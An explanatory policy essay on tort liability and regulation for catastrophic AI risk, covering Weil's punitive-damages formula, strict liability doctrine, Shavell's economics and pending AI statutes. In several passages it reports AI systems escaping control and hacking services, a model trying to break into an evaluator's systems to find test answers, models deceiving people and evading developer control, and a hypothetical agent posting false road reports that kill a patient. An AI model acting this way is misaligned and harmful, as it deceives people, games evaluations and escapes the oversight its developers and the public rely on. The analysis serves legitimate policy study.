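S is one plaintiff's punitive damages. N is the expected harm too large for anyone to pay, which is $2 billion in the example. C_P is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C_T is the total payable harm expected from the developer's conduct. E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, E_P is 1, and if they cut the risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2. E_A is the average of this measure over all the payable harm.

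Suppose the system also makes clerical errors that cost another 100 people $100,000 each, so that C_T is $20 million. Let E be 0.9 for deception and 0.1 for clerical errors, which makes the average 0.5. Each deceived participant then receives $18 million in punitive damages, and each victim of a clerical error receives $2 million. The total is still $2 billion, but most of it goes to the cases that reveal the kind of behaviour that could end in disaster.

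### What courts could do alone

State courts could adopt both strict liability and the new punitive damages without a statute, though Weil does not expect them to. Judges decide which activities count as abnormally dangerous. Weil told AXRP that adding advanced AI to those activities would be a fairly modest step, but that someone would first have to persuade the courts that the danger is real.

The law of punitive damages would need to change much more. Courts reserve these damages for defendants who acted with malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that punitive damages should instead make up for harm that never leads to a lawsuit. Courts did not take their advice, and Weil acknowledges that he carries less authority than Polinsky and Shavell.

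A state legislature could remove the malice requirement. Weil also suggests that legislatures require liability insurance. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could release the model only if it had enough insurance or capital to cover that harm. This would help with developers who sincerely believe their models are harmless, because an insurer would have to agree with them. Compulsory insurance has become a standard part of the proposal, and the Berkman Klein Center's notice for the talk *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* lists it beside strict liability and punitive damages.

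Legislatures can also announce a rule before the first accident, which matters because developers respond to the liability they expect. For this reason, Weil warns that in arguing for liability he is not arguing that judges should create it.

### Is advanced AI abnormally dangerous?

The American Law Institute's 1977 restatement lists six factors for judges to weigh in deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. Section 20 of its newer restatement on physical and emotional harm has only two requirements. The activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Blasting with dynamite meets both requirements. Driving is also dangerous, but it doesn't meet the second requirement because nearly everyone does it.

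Renee Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) argues that AI belongs in this category because its own creators acknowledge that they do not know what it can do. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) makes a narrower argument about hacking. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wrote it in July, after OpenAI disclosed that the escaped model behind the Hugging Face hack had breached several other services. He argues that, by developers' own account, their models are quickly getting better at breaking into computer systems and any guardrails will be imperfect. Some risk to digital infrastructure therefore remains whatever precautions a developer takes, just as some risk of flying debris remains when a careful crew blasts a tunnel.

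Porcaro would let victims recover from both the company that hosts a model and the one that uses it. Judges and juries would no longer have to study the latest research to decide what reasonable care looks like. He concedes that courts have traditionally applied strict liability to injuries and property damage, while hacks usually cause financial loss or data theft. He thinks courts might extend it to cyberattacks, especially those with physical effects, and that state legislatures could do so more easily.

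His example is also weak because it looks like carelessness. By his own description, OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to learn that it was responsible. Section 20 concerns the danger that remains after everyone has been careful, so a plaintiff would need evidence that well-guarded models also break out and cause serious physical damage.

The phrase "everyone involved" makes the doctrine hard to apply to misuse, because a terrorist who builds a weapon with a model's help is not taking reasonable care. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous items strictly liable on this theory. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a handgun case, Oregon's highest court held that the danger must come from the activity itself, not from improper use of the product. The doctrine therefore suits a model that causes harm on its own better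 than one that helps a criminal.

Ramakrishnan also doubts that advanced AI will stay uncommon. Dangerous capabilities are likely to spread to many developers, and section 20 excludes activities in common usage from strict liability. The restatement's commentary treats power lines and gas mains as common because they are found throughout the community, even though a single company may run them. This counts against a court treating frontier AI as uncommon because few companies train the models, however many people use them.

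Several companies may also contribute to one accident. If one trains a model, another adapts it and a third deploys it, Weil would have the court ask which of them did something abnormally dangerous, and apply negligence to the rest. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model for diagnosing rare diseases. He finds it hard to believe that any court would make the original developer pay for the resulting misdiagnosis. On Weil's approach, a court could avoid that result by finding that training this particular model was not abnormally dangerous.

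These obstacles constrain courts much more than legislatures, which could declare certain capabilities abnormally dangerous no matter how common they become. Such a rule would be much narrower than the "across-the-board strict liability" that *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticises as a siren song.

### Strict liability still depends on foresight

Strict liability makes a developer pay for only some of the harms that follow from its work. Section 20 covers only activities whose risk is foreseeable, and Weil himself limits liability to foreseeable harm that arises from whatever makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. Washington's highest court refused to apply strict liability because blasting is abnormally dangerous due to flying debris and violent shaking,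 not the reactions of nervous animals.

English law reached a similar limit in *Cambridge Water Co v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994). Until 1976, workers at a tannery near Cambridge regularly spilled small amounts of a solvent used to degrease pelts. The solvent seeped through the concrete floor into the chalk below and travelled to a borehole more than a mile away, which a water company used to supply the public. New drinking water standards led to tests in the 1980s that found the solvent, and the water company had to spend about £1 million on another source.

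The water company sued the tannery under *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), which makes people strictly liable when something dangerous that they keep on their land escapes. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that the rule covered storing the tannery's chemicals. But the tannery won because Lord Goff held that a defendant is liable only if it could have foreseen the relevant type of damage, even though taking every reasonable precaution is no defence. A reasonable supervisor at the tannery might have expected fumes from a large spill to overcome somebody, but would not have expected small spills to ruin a distant water supply.

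An AI developer could be in the tannery's position. If its model causes a type of harm that no reasonable developer could have anticipated, this kind of strict liability gives the victim nothing. Weil's punitive damages have the same limit. N is what a reasonable person would have estimated when the company trained or deployed the model, so a catastrophe that nobody could have imagined adds nothing to it. The proposal is much better suited to dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons, which experts have described but cannot put a dollar figure on.

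Lord Goff also thought that Parliament should generally decide which high-risk operations carry strict liability. He reasoned that a statute can identify the activities precisely, so that the people who carry them on know their legal position.

### Putting a number on the catastrophe

The $2 billion award depends on the jury's finding of a 0.2 percent chance, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate that chance from. Weil expects each side to hire experts, as litigants already do in technical cases. The jury would decide what the people who deployed this particular system should have thought its risk was, not how likely AI is to destroy humanity.

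He suggests that experts build the figure from tests of the model. For each route to catastrophe, they would estimate the chance that the model could take it, and the chance that it would if it could. If those chances were 5 percent and 4 percent, the route would add 0.2 percent to the total. The total is a minimum, since the experts will have missed some routes.

Weil argues that a jury is better placed than a regulator to estimate the risk, because by the time of the trial a system has failed and how it failed is informative. But he also insists that the jury judge the risk by what the developer knew or should have known beforehand. These positions are compatible only if the failure helps to show what a careful developer would have discovered. The award should not rise merely because an accident makes catastrophe feel more likely, and jurors may find it hard to separate that feeling from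 what the accident shows about the developer's foresight.

He is fairly unconcerned about jury errors, because developers will still expect to pay roughly the right amount if juries guess too high as often as too low. But expert estimates of catastrophic risk vary enormously. At 0.002 percent, the punitive damages in the clinical trial would be $20 million, and at 2 percent they would be $20 billion. A company worth $5 billion could pay the first award in full but only a quarter of the second, so the errors would not cancel out.

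The economist Robin Hanson earlier proposed a fixed formula that would leave juries less discretion. It would raise damages with the number of warning signs on a checklist that applied to the accident. Weil finds the formula's weights arbitrary and doubts that many of the signs can be judged simply present or absent. He thinks courts are unlikely to impose any such formula on juries, though a legislature could write a good one into a statute.

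His broader defence is that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of the danger, and that a regulator has to make that estimate earlier, from less evidence, and must also know which precautions work. He is right, but a regulator can often manage with a rough estimate. A cheap security measure to protect the model's weights may be worth requiring whether the risk is 0.02 percent or 2 percent. Punitive damages, however, rise in proportion to the estimate, so overestimating the probability a hundredfold would make the award a hundred times too large, and underestimating it would make the award too small by the same factor.

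### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

The punitive award in the clinical trial is 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has held that grossly excessive punitive damages violate constitutional due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it struck down a $2 million award to a man whose car had lost $4,000 in value. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be valid. At nine times compensation, each trial participant could receive at most $900,000 in punitive damages, so the company would pay $90 million for a risk that Weil values at $2 billion.

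Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), for example, the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, and the leading opinion considered the harm the defendant's scheme might have done if it had succeeded. He also suggests that a statute would give developers fair warning, which due process requires.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is harder for Weil to answer. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that any potential harm it considers must be to the plaintiff. Nearly all of Weil's trillion dollars of harm would fall on people outside the clinical trial, and fair warning does not solve that problem. A legislature might do better with a civil penalty paid to the state, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

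### Hiding or preventing only the small accidents

A developer might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil designed his formula to make this unprofitable. Suppose the company in the clinical trial halves the number of people its system deceives while the chance of catastrophe stays at 0.2 percent. Its compensation bill falls to $5 million, but it still pays $2 billion in punitive damages for the catastrophic risk. That sum is now divided among 50 victims instead of 100, so each receives $40 million.

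The formula fails if the company eliminates every small accident, because then nobody can sue. The company saves $2.01 billion, and the public still faces a risk worth $2 billion. Weil told AXRP that he worries about this outcome.

Strict liability could also encourage concealment. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps logs, which may later link the model to a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights instead, victims will find the link much harder to prove. Under negligence, the developer has to consider that a jury may fault it for choosing the riskier kind of release. Under strict liability, it no longer has that concern but still has an incentive to avoid creating evidence. Near-miss damages would give the company in the clinical trial example far more reason to hide what happened, and lawyers far more reason to find out, because each deceived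 participant would cost the company $20.1 million instead of $100,000.

### Catastrophes without a warning

Weil's proposal depends on small accidents happening before large ones. He expects some systems to reveal themselves because they pursue only a narrow goal and have no reason to hide once they have achieved it. Others may try to seize money or computers before they are able to succeed. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, suggested that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil answered that slightly different systems would probably fail in smaller ways, which would keep developers cautious, but he admitted that nobody knows.

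The larger the catastrophe, the more warning cases the scheme needs. If there are k warning cases for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs L, the developer must pay L/k in each warning case to cover the whole risk. L/k therefore can't exceed the most the developer could pay or insure. Weil gives the example of 1,000 warnings per catastrophe, which would let punitive damages cover harms up to 1,000 times that limit. He thinks 10 warnings would probably be too few. He told AXRP that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. With that limit, 1,000 warnings would cover a catastrophe of $10 trillion, and 10 would cover one of $100 billion.

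By the same arithmetic, the $2 billion award in the clinical trial example covers the whole risk only if an accident like the trial was certain to happen. If there was only a 10 percent chance of one, a company deciding whether to deploy the system would expect to pay $200 million. To make the company take the full risk into account, the jury would have to award $20 billion. Weil's formula produces that larger figure if C_T means the payable harm expected in advance, as he defines it. But he tells juries estimating C_T to use the harm the system has actually done, which brings the award back to $2 billion.

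Recent events suggest that warnings do occur, but that many would never become court cases. According to Porcaro, the OpenAI model breached at least four services, but the data it is known to have taken, answers to a hacking test, was fairly harmless. He also describes a model that, during an evaluation at Britain's AI Security Institute, tried to break into the institute's systems to find answers to a test it could not solve. A safety researcher might learn a great deal from both incidents about how such models could fail. But neither appears to have injured anyone, so neither could have led to an award of damages.

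Weil accepts that his scheme will not work for catastrophes that are likely to come without warning, and *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) lists other dangers it cannot address. Nobody could sue over AI-generated election propaganda, or over a company that publishes its methods and so pushes its rivals into a reckless race. Governments are often immune from suit, and officials respond more to politics than to damages. If warnings turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring developers to get approval before release, as drug companies must.

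## The case for legislating before the harm occurs

Supporters of ex ante regulation want rules in place before anyone knows whether small accidents will give warning of large ones. They propose duties ranging from incident reports, testing and outside audits to approval before release.

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives the standard economic account of when such rules control accidents better than lawsuits do. Shavell argues that the choice depends on four conditions:

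- Knowledge. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the people who run the activity, so it works best when they understand the risk better than a regulator does.
- Ability to pay. The threat of damages loses force once the harm exceeds everything the injurer owns.
- Chance of a lawsuit. The threat also loses force if victims may never sue.
- Administrative cost. Courts spend money only after an accident, while a regulator has to supervise everyone, including companies that never hurt anybody.

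### The conditions applied to frontier AI

Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. But a court can use that knowledge only if someone explains it, and Ramakrishnan points out that injured people may struggle to find expert witnesses. Many of the leading independent testing groups were founded by former employees of the labs and depend on the labs for access to models. Developers also have less of an advantage on the worst dangers, since nobody yet understands well how a model might escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon.

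Some harms are more likely than others to lead to a lawsuit. A family that loses a child after months of chatbot conversations knows which company to sue. But van der Merwe and colleagues observe that someone whose bank password is stolen with a model's help may never learn that AI was involved. They add that tort law is poorly suited to harm spread thinly over many people.

Administrative cost is usually an argument against regulation, but it is a weaker one for frontier AI because there are few companies to supervise. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Justin Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that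 each would have to hire independent auditors every six months, which makes ten audits a year for the five. The draft would also give the supervising office $300 million over about three years. Even a slight reduction in the risk of a very large disaster would justify this spending, but it would be hard to justify if the audits found nothing that the companies would have missed.

### A company that cannot pay

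The case for regulation is clearest when a company could not pay the damages a court would award. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and could remove that risk for $100 million. Removing it would prevent $1 billion in expected harm, but the developer can lose no more than its $20 billion, so its expected liability is at most $20 million. Liability alone therefore gives it too little financial reason to spend the $100 million.

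- Society's expected loss: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion
- The developer's expected loss: 0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million

The precaution is worth ten times what it costs, but the developer would have to spend $100 million to save itself $20 million. It therefore has no financial reason to take the precaution, even if it would certainly lose in court. Negligence law does not help, because a developer that escapes liability by being careful still saves at most $20 million.

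A richer developer, worth more than $100 billion, would buy this precaution. But if the precaution cost $600 million, even a developer worth $500 billion would refuse it, although society would gain $400 million.

A safety rule changes the company's incentives because it can be fined for skipping the precaution, whether or not a catastrophe follows. The June draft would allow civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If the precaution were part of the developer's safety plan, skipping it for a year could cost $365 million. Even with a one in three chance of getting caught, the developer would expect to pay about $122 million, which is more than the precaution costs and well within its means. However, the rule only works if somebody knows the precaution exists and puts it in the plan.

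### Why the two work better together

In a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell modelled liability and regulation together. Regulators set imperfect rules because they lack perfect information. Liability gives imperfect incentives because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay in full. He found that neither is always better and that using both is generally best.

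An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Developer A could cause an accident costing $1 billion, and Developer B could cause one costing $10 billion. Without testing, each has a 2 percent chance of an accident. Basic testing costs $5 million and lowers the chance to 1 percent, while thorough testing costs $20 million and lowers it to 0.5 percent. Both developers can pay, but victims recover damages only 40 percent of the time, and the regulator cannot tell which developer is more dangerous.

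| Arrangement | A's testing | B's testing | Cost of testing plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule requiring basic testing | Basic | Basic | $120 million |
| Rule requiring thorough testing | Thorough | Thorough | $95 million |
| Liability alone | None | Thorough | $90 million |
| Basic rule plus liability | Basic | Thorough | $85 million |

With liability alone, A skips testing because it expects to pay for less than half of the harm. The basic rule makes A test. B knows how dangerous its own model is, and the threat of lawsuits leads it to do more than the rule requires.

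Existing law connects liability and regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, and usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe tort law's role as subsidiary, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one instrument for frontier AI. Shavell's result also supports Marcus's call for both liability and regulation.

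### Liability can discourage developers from looking

Ramakrishnan used to be more hopeful about relying on tort law. In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, he suggested that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that they are emerging and that regulation is urgently needed. Two of his reasons go beyond Shavell's conditions.

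The prospect of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate dangers. Suppose a developer's researchers suspect that a new model occasionally encourages users to stop taking their medication. If they investigate, their records may help the company show that it took reasonable care. But the same records could help a plaintiff prove that the model caused an injury and that the company knew of the danger, which might expose it to punitive damages. If the researchers drop the question, they create no such evidence.

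Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can order them to test their products and report the results. AI developers face much less of this pressure, even though the public is unusually dependent on them to find out what their products can do. Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the problem, because evidence of carelessness could still increase the damages a plaintiff is awarded.

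His evidence comes mainly from lawsuits over toxic substances and other dangerous products. He does not identify an AI developer that abandoned a safety test for fear of being sued, and the largest developers publish long safety reports. OpenAI itself disclosed that its escaped model had breached several services. However, no developer has yet faced a ruinous verdict based on its own research, so their current openness is weak evidence of what they would do after one.

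Ramakrishnan's other reason concerns a company already facing ruin. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion learns that its model has caused $30 billion of harm, and it expects to lose the resulting lawsuit in three years. If it carries on cautiously, its owners will end up with nothing. It could instead rush out a new model with a 10 percent chance of earning $50 billion, a 10 percent chance of causing another $100 billion of harm, and an 80 percent chance of neither.

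If the new model succeeds, the owners keep $40 billion after paying for the first disaster. A second disaster would cost them nothing, because they have already lost everything. The gamble therefore has an expected value of $4 billion for them, but it exposes other people to an expected loss of $10 billion, twice the model's expected earnings.

Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law may weaken the temptation, because the company might still win the first case and a jury could hold its later recklessness against it. He thinks the prospect of a government bailout would not remove the temptation, because the executives who make the decision could still lose their fortunes and positions. This argument applies only to a developer in serious financial trouble. Damages can no longer deter such a developer, but a regulator with the power to suspend development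 could still stop it.

### Rules for harms that nobody has imagined

Supporters of regulation accept that legislators cannot write a rule against a harm nobody has thought of, but argue that a statute can govern how developers look for danger, what they must tell others, and how quickly they must be able to stop a model.

A black swan is a rare, extreme event that people fail to anticipate. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Noam Kolt argues that AI rules have focused on immediate harms, and proposes principles of "algorithmic preparedness" for larger ones, much as governments prepare for pandemics before knowing which virus will cause them.

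In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ramakrishnan propose organising such rules around the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, instead of around particular models or uses. Rules about models have to specify in advance which ones are dangerous, often by the computing power used to train them, whereas rules about companies can cover everything a company does that affects risk, including safety tests, protection against insiders and the internal use of unreleased models. They argue that the chief task, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. The possible requirements range from disclosing certain activities to close government supervision of the kind that nuclear plants receive.

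Testing and reporting duties could help even with harms missing from a developer's list of hazards. Before release, outside testers who weren't limited to that list might find the dangerous use. After release, a company required to report serious incidents would alert officials to the first small loss within days or weeks, whereas a lawsuit might take years and end in a private settlement. Officials could then warn other developers, and the harm would become a known risk.

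Unlike a test for a particular hazard, a reliable way to shut a model down would limit the damage even if nobody had predicted what would go wrong. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a bipartisan House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require developers to maintain a shutdown mechanism. Someone would still have to notice the problem in time, and the model must not be able to defeat the mechanism.

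This answers the objection only in part. If the first sign of a new hazard is a catastrophe, an incident report comes too late, as would Weil's near-miss damages. A reporting duty can also have the same fault that Ramakrishnan finds in liability, because a company cannot report a danger it has avoided looking for. Legislators would also have to require companies to look for dangers, or send in outsiders to do it. Even outsiders may miss some. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits, told Associated Press for *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

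### Where existing statutes still rely on foresight

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly regulates process. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that covers their cybersecurity, governance and procedures for handling incidents, according to JD Supra. They must also assess whether their models could pose a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal research site.

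The word "foreseeable" brings the courts' test into the statute. If California accused a developer of failing to assess some hazard, the developer could reply that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, as it would in a negligence case. But the statute still lets regulators raise the question of foreseeability before anyone is hurt, and it requires developers to publish their security and governance practices even if nobody can yet name the hazard those practices will prevent.

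SB 53 also addresses part of Ramakrishnan's worry about disclosure. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, lets them do so confidentially. A plaintiff's lawyer therefore cannot simply read these summaries, although a court could still order the company to hand over the underlying research.

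SB 53's incident reporting rules can miss serious escapes that injure nobody. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two, theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only as the fourth kind, and only if it had deceived OpenAI. California's legislature could have required reports of every serious escape, including those that serve as warnings but never reach court because they harm nobody.

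New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in 2025 than it is now. That version covered "critical harm", which included autonomous conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person did it, and barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The legislature later dropped that ban and rewrote the act to follow California's closely, including its definition of catastrophic risk as foreseeable and material. A bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website uses the same phrase. The original ban would have regulated more than developers' procedures, but officials would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, and juries already face that problem under negligence law.

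The European Union's AI Act uses the broader term "systemic risk", which applies to the most capable general-purpose models and has no minimum number of deaths. A risk qualifies if it has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Foreseeability therefore matters less than in California, since a regulator could argue that a very widely used model poses a systemic risk through its reach alone.

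The Act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, comes much closer than California's law to requiring developers to look for hazards they have not foreseen. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other systemic risks, and their tests must include open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour. These steps do not guarantee that developers will find the hazards they have not foreseen.

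### Federal drafts

Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers than the states have adopted, but none of the proposals had become law by early December 2026.

The most developed proposal began as the June House draft, a 269-page text by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Like California's statute, it limits its definition of catastrophic risk to foreseeable risks. In July the sponsors introduced its safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill follows the entity-based approach, with duties that increase with a company's size. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, the top tier consists of companies with revenues above $5 billion that spend at least $10 billion on AI development.

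The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only three routes: a model might help someone develop or release a weapon, do something without meaningful human oversight that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or evade the control of its developer or user. The third route is useful for unknown harms because it doesn't specify what the model does after evading control. But the risk must be foreseeable, and the deaths or damage must occur in a single incident. A thousand separate accidents costing $10 million each would fall outside the definition, despite doing $10 billion of damage in total.

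*The FRONTIER Act*, in the text on Lori Trahan's website, would also require more of auditors than the June draft, which has them check only whether a developer follows its own safety plan, however weak. Licensed outside organisations would judge whether a very large developer's framework is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk to acceptable levels. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power could be used against a company in distress that was about to release a model with obvious dangers, but it would do little about a hazard that nobody had recognised.

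The FRONTIER Act has not advanced far. Akul Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that it was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Trahan was rewriting it and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Her version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. It would also override only state laws weaker than the federal one, whereas the June draft would have frozen state regulation of AI development for three years. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

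Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported on 11 September that negotiators wanted to give the government a more direct power, to block the release of models it considered unsafe. Companies would be able to challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also owe a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products.

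This duty resembles the one in negligence law. The main difference is that an official could enforce it without waiting for an injured person to sue. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

A power to block releases would also force somebody to decide the cases in which the Hand formula gives no answer. The outcome would depend largely on who bears the burden of proof, because whoever bears it will often fail. The model will then stay unreleased if the developer must show that it is safe enough, and will be released if the government must show that it is too dangerous. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have, and Alina Maria Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) noted on 14 September that they had published no text.

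By the end of September the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election. President Trump had already said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a bill.

On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, released a framework of her own. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, would write safety standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm. Independent auditors would check that developers met them before release. Developers would have to report dangerous cyber capabilities, failures of critical safeguards and loss of control over autonomous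 agents. As summarised, the framework would require these reports even if no one had been injured, so they could cover an escape like the one in July.

Cantwell's framework is an outline, and a bill would have to settle the details that determine how strong it is. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomes the reliance on this agency because its standards are usually voluntary and easy to revise. But if developers had to pass an audit before release, the standards would become compulsory in practice. Allison Grande's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026) reports that a House Democrat released a draft on the same day as Cantwell's framework that would make it easier to sue AI developers.

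Democrats won both chambers in November, so Cantwell could chair the committee again from January. But on 4 December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state rules.

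## The case for statutes that set liability rules and leave cases to courts

A legislature can also set liability rules without creating a regulator. It decides who is liable for a kind of harm and what the injured person has to prove, and judges and juries apply those rules to the facts of each case. Supporters want trials to keep examining particular accidents closely, but they don't want the basic rules to depend on which case reaches a judge first.

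Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make AI creators liable for what they build. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Bessent and David Sacks think existing liability laws work better than new rules. But Weil warns in the same article that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". If he is right, the law has to change before lawsuits can check AI companies in the way the White House expects.

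A statute could change it in four ways: by removing a defence, creating a claim, fixing what a defendant must have known, or shielding companies that comply with set standards. A hypothetical accident helps to compare them. A delivery company uses an AI agent to plan its routes. The agent discovers that it can clear traffic from the drivers' path by posting false reports of closed roads to a navigation app. One report diverts an ambulance, and the patient dies. Nobody told the agent to post false reports, and nobody in the industry had thought that an agent might. The patient's family sues the developer.

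### Removing a defence

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from asserting that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

Air Canada made the best-known attempt at this argument. In 2022 its chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's senators, cites the case and acknowledges that no defendant is known to have won with such a defence.

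Supporters wanted to rule out the argument anyway. The Organization for Social Media Safety, one of the bill's two sponsors, argued that Californians could not wait decades while companies tried out new legal theories in court. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, called the bill a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

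The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that courts might read the bill so broadly that a defendant could not present any evidence about how its AI system behaved, even evidence that something else caused the accident. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) contained only a definition of AI and the ban on the defence when Krell introduced it that January. The final statute expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

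In the ambulance case, the developer could not argue to the jury that the agent, rather than the company, was to blame. But it could still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen false road reports, and if the jury agreed, the family would lose its negligence claim. The two arguments are very close, because an agent's freedom to choose its own methods is often the reason nobody foresaw what it would do. A developer can therefore use much of the same evidence to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

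AB 316 is still useful against a company that knew its agent was unreliable and hopes to blame the software, but it changes the law very little for harms that nobody foresaw. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* describes the ban on this defense as "narrow but targeted", and at least one plaintiff has already invoked it.

### Creating a claim

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would go much further. It would let people sue AI developers in federal court and classify AI systems as products in those suits. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley says parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently.

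A person harmed by an AI system could choose among four claims:

- Careless design. The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system, which includes training and testing it.
- Inadequate warnings. The developer failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings.
- A broken promise. The system did not live up to a specific statement the developer made about it.
- A dangerous defect. The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The developer is liable for this even if it "exercised all possible care".

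The bill would close both gaps that Ramakrishnan finds in negligence law. It counts financial loss and serious emotional distress as harm, so the customer who bought a boiler because of a model's false statement could sue without showing that a human salesperson would have committed fraud. In a design case, it would also let the jury infer a defect from the accident itself if such accidents ordinarily result from defects and other causes do not fully explain this one. Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, judges would allow much the same inference, state by state.

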